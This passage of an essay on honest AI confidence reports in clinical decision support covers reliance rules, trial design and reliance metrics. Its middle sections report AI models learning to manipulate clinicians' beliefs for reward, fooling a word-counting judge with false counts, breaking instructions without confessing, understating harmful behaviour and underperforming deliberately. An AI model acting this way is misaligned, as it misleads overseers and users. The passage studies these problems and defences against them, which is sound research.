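A critic could accept all these safeguards and still object that separation only moves the manipulation from the confidence report to the reliance layer, which exists to influence people. Suppose software chooses the wording, colour and timing of the recommendation for each clinician, and developers reward it when the final diagnosis is right. After thousands of cases, it may learn to show red warnings to a radiologist who obeys them late in her shift, and to mention audits to a colleague who worries about blame. Every statement could be true but misleading, like the earlier label with its 85% success rate, and software that searches for effective labels could easily find more like it.

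Defenders of the design can reply that the reliance layer doesn't need that much freedom. A single threshold in whole percentage points has about 100 possible settings, few enough for a committee to work out what each would mean for patients, whereas a layer that chooses one of ten wordings for each of ten confidence levels has ten billion. A committee that approves a simple rule must also give its name and reasons on the label, and the clinician can still see the AI's honest confidence report of 70%.

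This reply is convincing when people set the rule from the costs of errors and clinicians' accuracy without AI. It is weaker when the committee approves whatever worked best in a trial with clinicians. Suppose clinicians skip the second reading when a finding falls just short of the threshold. A threshold of 90% might get them to check the 79% findings, and so perform best in the trial, even though the department's costs justify 80%. The committee would then have chosen 90% for its effect on behaviour. Staff could see the number, but they would be misled about the reason for it unless the label explained the choice.

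The honest number also protects only people who use it. A clinician who fears blame may follow a recommendation against her own judgement, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Human approval doesn't help if the committee wants to steer people badly, for example to save money.

The objection therefore holds for a reliance layer that learns from how clinicians react. Such a layer can manage beliefs just as an inflated confidence display does, and a hospital should test it as a persuasive system. If the layer is instead a simple rule with stated reasons, the objection establishes only that the rule influences people, which is an openly stated part of the design.

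### Tracing the path from report to reward

Developers can look for these routes before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how an AI system's decisions affect other things and its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to identify incentives. For a single decision, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. A reward for correct final decisions creates this path:

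report → clinician's belief → final decision → reward

With the Brier reward, the report and the true diagnosis each point directly to the reward, and the clinician's belief isn't on any path. If the person who records the diagnosis has seen the report, a path through belief returns:

report → judge's belief → recorded diagnosis → reward

Selecting versions of the AI by team accuracy adds another path to the diagram, because the selection acts as a reward. But the diagram can include only the links its designer knows about. If nobody knows that the judges can see the AI's confidence figure, that arrow will be missing.

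Sometimes a developer wants to reward a result that depends partly on beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which rewards an action's effects except those that come through its influence on a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. To calculate the reward, the developer assumes that this part changed as it would have under some default action.

Researchers tested this in a simulation of content recommendation in which users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The software periodically replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which favoured those that made users' tastes more predictable. The researchers instead scored each recommender as if users' preferences had stayed the same or had drifted as they would under a default. Preferences changed less, accuracy did not fall meaningfully,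 and training took less than 15% longer.

People's preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them. The method removes the incentive to influence people but not the influence itself, so it makes a system safe only if unintended influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

A supplier could apply the method by scoring each model version as if clinicians had formed their beliefs from a calibrated display, but this would need a good simulation of how clinicians form beliefs. The researchers point out that experiments alone can't identify such effects once they unfold over several steps, so the supplier would also have to make further assumptions. For the confidence report, the Brier reward with blinded judges is simpler because the report can't affect the reward by changing clinicians' beliefs, so no correction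 is needed.

### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI has tested a similar separation of rewards for a model's account of its own conduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, which lists the instructions that applied and states whether the answer followed them. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps its reward for the answer and earns more by admitting the cheating.

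In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those.

The researchers also trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers by writing false word counts beside its sentences. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted to breaking the instructions in nearly every case where it had.

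*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the rewards for honesty and cheating. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so cheating earns more reward. When it confesses, it can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more than trying to trick the judge again. In follow-up tests, explicit admissions of most kinds of misbehaviour became more common after training, but they appeared to become less common on one test of deliberate underperformance. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer our questions honestly without revealing problems we didn't know to ask about.

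Some commenters on Barak and colleagues' post doubted that the argument would hold for more capable models, because they worried about misconduct that people would struggle to notice. In its confession, a model could write what a human reviewer would have said after looking at the obvious evidence, and checking that confession would be as hard as checking the original work. Suppose the judge would spot a hidden shortcut one time in a hundred, but would misunderstand an honest account and mark it wrong one time in twenty. If both count equally against the model, it earns more reward by not reporting the shortcut.

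*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives another reason for caution about self-reports. When researchers asked models how they would behave in situations described in the abstract, the answers barely predicted what the models did, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.22 depending on the form of the question. Models also understated their harmful behaviour. This doesn't refute the confession results, because predicting one's behaviour is a different task from reporting on an answer just given.

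A confidence report has an advantage over a confession because people can check it against outcomes. If someone can establish the diagnosis independently, the score doesn't depend on whether the judge finds the report convincing. For questions that only another model can judge, the score depends on how convincing that model finds the report or confession.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

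The most ambitious version of the separated design is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It centres on a model, the Predictor, that estimates the probability of statements about the world without pursuing goals of its own. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a formal argument for its safety. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data in which most text appears as a claim someone made ("a doctor wrote that the scan was clear") rather than as established fact. This is meant to keep it from adopting the writers' goals and biases.

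Its training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of publishing its predictions never determine its reward. Developers also may not use those effects to choose future versions. These rules prevent user ratings and team accuracy from reintroducing a reward for managing beliefs, but developers give up some of the easiest information to collect. A hospital that wants to use its own records to correct the model would have to make sure that the AI's earlier reports hadn't influenced those records.

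Separate, auditable code decides what to do with the predictions. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without releasing it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α, the system withholds it. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 would block it and a threshold of 1.5 would allow it. As in the X-ray clinic, people can change the threshold without changing the probabilities.

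Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would reward that pattern. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate predictions, or dangers that the data doesn't reveal. They also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it.

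*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a safe system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The hospital's design needs them too, because a badly chosen α can let harm through even when the reported probability of harm is honest.

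## Testing a separated system against the alternatives

Nobody yet knows whether an honest confidence figure with a labelled rule for when to rely on the AI leads to as many correct decisions as an inflated figure. A trial could test this by randomly assigning each person one of five versions of the same aid. Everyone would judge the same kinds of cases, and every version that shows the AI's answers would show the same ones.

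| Version | What happens with a finding that has a 70% chance of being correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | The person sees only the image |
| Calibrated confidence | The person sees the AI's finding and "70%" |
| Inflated display | The person sees the finding and "86%" |
| Labelled rule | The person sees the finding, "70%" and "Study rule: accept findings above 60%", with the reason for the rule |
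| Automatic routing | The software applies the same rule and accepts the finding; people decide only the cases at 60% or below, with the figure in view |

Each comparison isolates one thing:

- Calibrated confidence against the person alone gives the value of the AI's honest information.
- The inflated display against calibrated confidence gives the gain from inflation, which was 5.2 points in the UK experiments.
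- The labelled rule against calibrated confidence gives the effect of the rule.
- The labelled rule against the inflated display answers the main question.
- Automatic routing against the labelled rule gives the price, or the benefit, of letting people overrule the rule.

The main comparison is fair only if both versions get the same preparation. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their inflated confidence levels to users' reactions beforehand. Researchers could fit the inflation in a pilot study, set the rule using the same pilot's records of how often unaided people were right, and then keep both fixed during the main study. A rule also adds a line of text, which might make people check more carefully, so the calibrated version without a rule needs a line of similar length that gives no guidance.

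The trial should include an AI that is much better than its users and one that is only slightly better, since inflating the AI's confidence has helped people in the first case and hurt them in the second. Some participants should also learn the right answer after each decision. Li and Steyvers showed that people who get this feedback learn to discount inflated confidence, so a short trial without it would overstate the benefit of inflation.

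### Trials that come close

No published trial seems to have compared an inflated display with a calibrated figure plus a labelled rule. The closest is an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants judged whether statements were true, given GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each one was. In the first stage, the researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements people classified correctly when the AI's probability was *x*. Someone who copies the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Where *V*(*x*) is lower than that, the AI should decide alone.

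The researchers then used these estimates to design five policies, which they tested on new participants. Their updated plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), specified 2,000 people, each judging eight statements under every policy. The best policy automated the decision when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and showed people the probability for the remaining statements. Hiding the probability for these statements made no detectable difference. When people made every decision, seeing the AI's probability significantly improved their accuracy, and a "stoplight" with only three signals did about as well as the exact figure. All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions.

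This experiment included the person alone, calibrated confidence and automatic routing, but not an inflated display or a labelled recommendation. Participants saw every signal, including the stoplight, as a probability, a format the researchers chose to avoid effects of wording. Their method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a signal conveys. If that were true, a labelled rule would have no effect, since anyone who sees 70% knows it is above 60%. But judges in Kentucky became more lenient when the state added a recommendation to unchanged scores, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

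*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also cautions that the assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. A radiologist and an AI reading the same image probably share much more evidence.

A trial also needs cases where people can improve on the AI's accuracy, because otherwise it can't show whether a rule helps them do so. The researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone on this task.

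*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) offers some support for recommendations. It simplifies an AI's signal into a few levels "without deception". As Agarwal and colleagues describe the result, a two-level signal, which users could read as a recommended action, beat the full probability. But that signal replaced the probability, while a separated system shows both. The exact figure might weaken the recommendation or make people more willing to accept it.

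### Counting good and bad reliance separately

The main outcome should be the total harm from errors, using the committee's weights for misses and false alarms, with team accuracy reported beside it. In the deferral study by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy was similar, but harm rose 15% for a clinic that counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Researchers should also count how often people follow right advice, override wrong advice, follow wrong advice and override right advice, the four categories in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). When a question has more than two possible answers, someone who overrides wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer.

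Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, illustrate why the separate counts matter. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, with 20 students in each of five groups. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students who saw the AI's written explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw a probability for each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was therefore

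Explanations: 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%

Probabilities: 0.6 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60.5%

These totals look similar, but if the AI's accuracy fell to 40%, the same behaviour would give 43.4% and 52.8%. Neither difference in behaviour was statistically significant in this small experiment, so the figures only show how the totals are calculated.

On logic questions from a law-school admission test, the ranking reversed. Students with written explanations reached 72.5%, compared with 47.0% for those with probabilities. ChatGPT-5 had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers, and nobody had calibrated those probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about how honest ones would perform. It does suggest that explanations can have a larger effect than confidence displays. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports something similar for question answering. The AI's confidence did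 little to predict whether people switched answers, while explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The five-version trial should therefore show the same explanation, or none, in every version with AI advice.

Tests should also measure time. Participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, although this hardly reduced the quality of their own evidence. A clinician who saves a minute per image may be working more efficiently or may have stopped looking, and a hospital can't tell which from the time alone.

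### What people believe after the decision

Two displays can lead users to the same decisions but different beliefs. Suppose 100 findings each have a 70% chance of being correct. Users of the inflated display see 86% and accept all of them. Users of the labelled rule see 70%, follow the rule and also accept all of them. Both groups are right about 70 times. If researchers ask how likely each finding is to be correct, users who take the figures at face value will say 86% in the first group and 70% in the second. The average Brier penalty is about 0.24 for the inflated display and 0.21 for the rule.

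The false belief causes harm later, when someone else relies on it. A surgeon who operates only when the probability is above 80% might ask the clinician how sure she is of the finding. If she answers 86%, the surgeon operates on patients whose actual probability is below 80%. Team accuracy on the original task would not reveal this harm.

The new trial needs to ask participants for a decision and a probability separately, because people's decisions don't reliably show what probability they have in mind. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer, and no fixed cut-off linked the two. The fact-checking experiment can't show whether this happened there, because participants moved one slider and the researchers counted anything above 50% as "true". Participants in the new trial should receive a small payment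 based on the Brier score of their probabilities. Giving a probability may change later decisions, so some participants in each version should not be asked for one.

Ratings of general confidence are too vague for this purpose. When Cohen and colleagues added explanations to the AI's answers for 27 students, confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale while accuracy stayed at about 49%.

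Participants should also state how likely their own answer is to be right before they see the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own evidence. They judged the AI's figures about right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that also found that people who overestimate their own competence tend to rely on AI too little. If people usually under-rely on AI because they are overconfident in themselves, a display that inflates the AI's confidence offsets that overconfidence by misleading them about the AI.

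### How much people rely, and on which advice

The four counts record accepting a wrong finding as bad reliance, even when the finding had a 90% chance of being correct and accepting it was a good decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with an ideal user who sees the same information and chooses whichever answer is better on average.

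They define the reliance level γ over the cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own first answer:

γ = P(final answer is the AI's | the two answers differ)

They then compare four scores. *R*₀ is the better of two simple strategies, always following the AI or always following the person. *R* is the ideal user's score. *R*(γ) is the score of an ideal user who must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as real people do, but may choose the best cases for it. *B* is the score real people achieve. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

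Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*(γ)) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*(γ) − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In an invented example, a clinician and an AI agree on 700 of 1,000 findings and are right on 630 of those. They disagree on the other 300, which fall into three groups that an ideal user could tell apart.

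| Disagreements | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 where the AI's evidence is strong | 90 | 10 |
| 100 where it is moderate | 60 | 40 |
| 100 where it is weak | 30 | 70 |

Always following the AI gives 810 correct findings, and always following the clinician gives 750, so *R*₀ is 810. The ideal user follows the AI in the top two groups and gets 850. Suppose clinicians using one display accept the AI's answer in only 100 disagreements and get 810 correct. The best they could have done with 100 acceptances is 830. Of the possible 40-finding gain, 20 are reliance loss (850 − 830) and 20 are discrimination loss (830 − 810).

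Clinicians using another display accept the AI's answer 200 times, which is the ideal number, and also end up with 810. Their reliance loss is zero and their discrimination loss is 1. An inflated display might help clinicians who accept too few answers, but it would do little for those who accept the right number in the wrong cases, because it raises the figures without changing their order.

This split can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help people with law-school questions because the explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did accept slightly too much advice, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the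 AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from adding people's answers to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from working together.

The measure requires each person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and some workplaces won't have those first answers. The ideal user's score is also hard to estimate if every case is unique, because a computer can find chance patterns that push the estimate higher than anyone could score. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a cautious version of the estimate that groups similar cases. The new trial could group cases by the AI's confidence and the person's own.

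### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the calibrated version gives 75% accuracy and the labelled rule gives 78%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22] / (0.78 − 0.75)² ≈ 3,130 decisions

This formula treats the decisions as independent, but one person's results tend to be alike because some people are more skilled or careful than others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. If each person makes *m* decisions, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 32 decisions each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 2.55. Each version then needs about 8,000 decisions from 250 people, so all five versions need 1,250 people.

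Adding cases per person reduces the number of people needed, but even with unlimited cases, each version would need about 160 people. Vodrahalli and colleagues had about 25 people per display on each task. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per group with ten questions each, so at the same ρ they could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

Finding no difference between the labelled rule and the inflated display would not prove that the rule keeps the gain. Researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept. If the limit is 2.6 points, half the UK gain, and both versions really reach 78%, they need about 320 people per version to rule out a larger shortfall with the same power. For a limit of 2 points, they need about 540 per version.

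These are large numbers for a medical trial. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists. A hospital could use fewer people by having each try several versions, as in the fact-checking experiment, so that differences in skill cancel out. But people who notice that a display is inflated may distrust the honest figures they see afterwards. A safer way to reduce the number is to have everyone judge some cases alone at the start and adjust for their skill. The cases should come from a large pool, or the result may depend on a few unusual images.

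### Policies that no user has tried

Some of the most impressive results for reliance guidance are calculated from answers that had already been collected. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers in the puzzle experiment would have been if software had used the AI's answer whenever the AI's highest probability exceeded its second-highest by more than ten percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. No student worked under this policy, and the 69.5% figure comes from the same 20 people's answers.

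The simulation by Kong and colleagues shows how such a policy can also fail. The simulated rule's 2.6-point gain with GPT-4o came from taking the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the real participants took it in 70%. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. The researchers attribute this to the rule using only the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question, while people could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

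In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) used software that learns when to trust the human and when to trust the AI. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an option, receives a reward based on the result and gradually learns which option suits which circumstances. The researchers ran three such algorithms on records from earlier experiments about speed dating, released defendants and bowel lesions. The best algorithm for each set of records raised the total reward by 10% to 38%.

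In the bowel-lesion records, 21 specialists assisted by AI were right about 85% of the time. The best algorithm's choices were right about 96% of the time, but another algorithm reached only 75%, and a hospital would have to pick one before knowing the results. The records contain 8,619 diagnoses of 504 videos, so each video appears about 17 times on average. The software may therefore have learned to recognise individual lesions, which wouldn't help with new patients. Henrique and Santos did not show the guidance to anyone and left its effect on users to future work.

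All these calculations assume that people would accept the guidance and otherwise behave as before. But the German radiologists accepted only 48% of the alerts they saw, and clinicians in the deferral study changed their diagnoses when they learned that the AI had deferred to them. A good simulated result is therefore a reason to test the policy in a trial.

### Checks after launch

A trial shows how one rule worked with one model for a limited time. After launch, the hospital should focus its calibration checks on findings near the threshold and watch for reports that bunch just above it, which can mean that the rule has leaked into the model's reward.

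Clinicians' overrides need checking as well. If clinicians overrule the AI on 40 yes-or-no findings and are right on 25 and wrong on 15, their overrides have added a net ten correct findings. The hospital should check all overrides or a random sample, because those that lead to complaints are mostly bad.

Compliance can rise or fall over time. A rise might mean that staff have learned the rule is good or that they have stopped thinking about it. To tell these apart, the hospital can check whether staff still catch the errors in randomly checked cases where the rule's advice was wrong. It also needs a dated log of every change to the model, the threshold and the label, with the reason and the person responsible. If compliance jumps from 60% to 75% in March and the log shows that the committee lowered the threshold on 1 March, staff may be complying more because they find the new rule easier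 to follow.

The hardest problem is still the findings that nobody checks. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their method needs prompt and accurate feedback, and that in practice results may arrive late, contain errors or never arrive. In the earlier 1,000-case table, the AI keeps 700 findings and gets 65 of them wrong. If only one error in five is discovered, the hospital will record 13 errors and an accuracy of 98%, when the true figure is 91%. A committee that believed the records might let the AI handle more cases.

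The random checks suggested earlier can correct this if the hospital weights each checked finding by the number of findings it represents. Suppose the hospital checks one in five of the 300 findings marked 85% and one in ten of the 400 marked 95%. It should find about nine errors among the 60 it checks from the first group and two among the 40 from the second. Each error counts as five in the first group and ten in the second, so the estimate is 9 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 65 errors. One round of checks gives only a rough figure, so the hospital would need to combine several.

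Before the trial, the hospital should write down which results would stop it. If the labelled rule does no better than the calibrated figure alone, the hospital can drop the rule and keep the figure. If errors do more harm with the labelled system than when people work alone, the hospital should not launch the system.

After launch, the hospital should suspend the rule if findings just above the threshold are clearly less reliable than the threshold requires. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the hospital checks 320 randomly chosen findings that the model reported with 80% to 85% confidence. If 240 of them are correct, the accuracy is 75%, and the 95% confidence interval ends just below 80%. By the committee's standard, those findings should have had a second reading, so every finding should get one until the developers have recalibrated the model and new checks confirm that its confidence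 figures are accurate.
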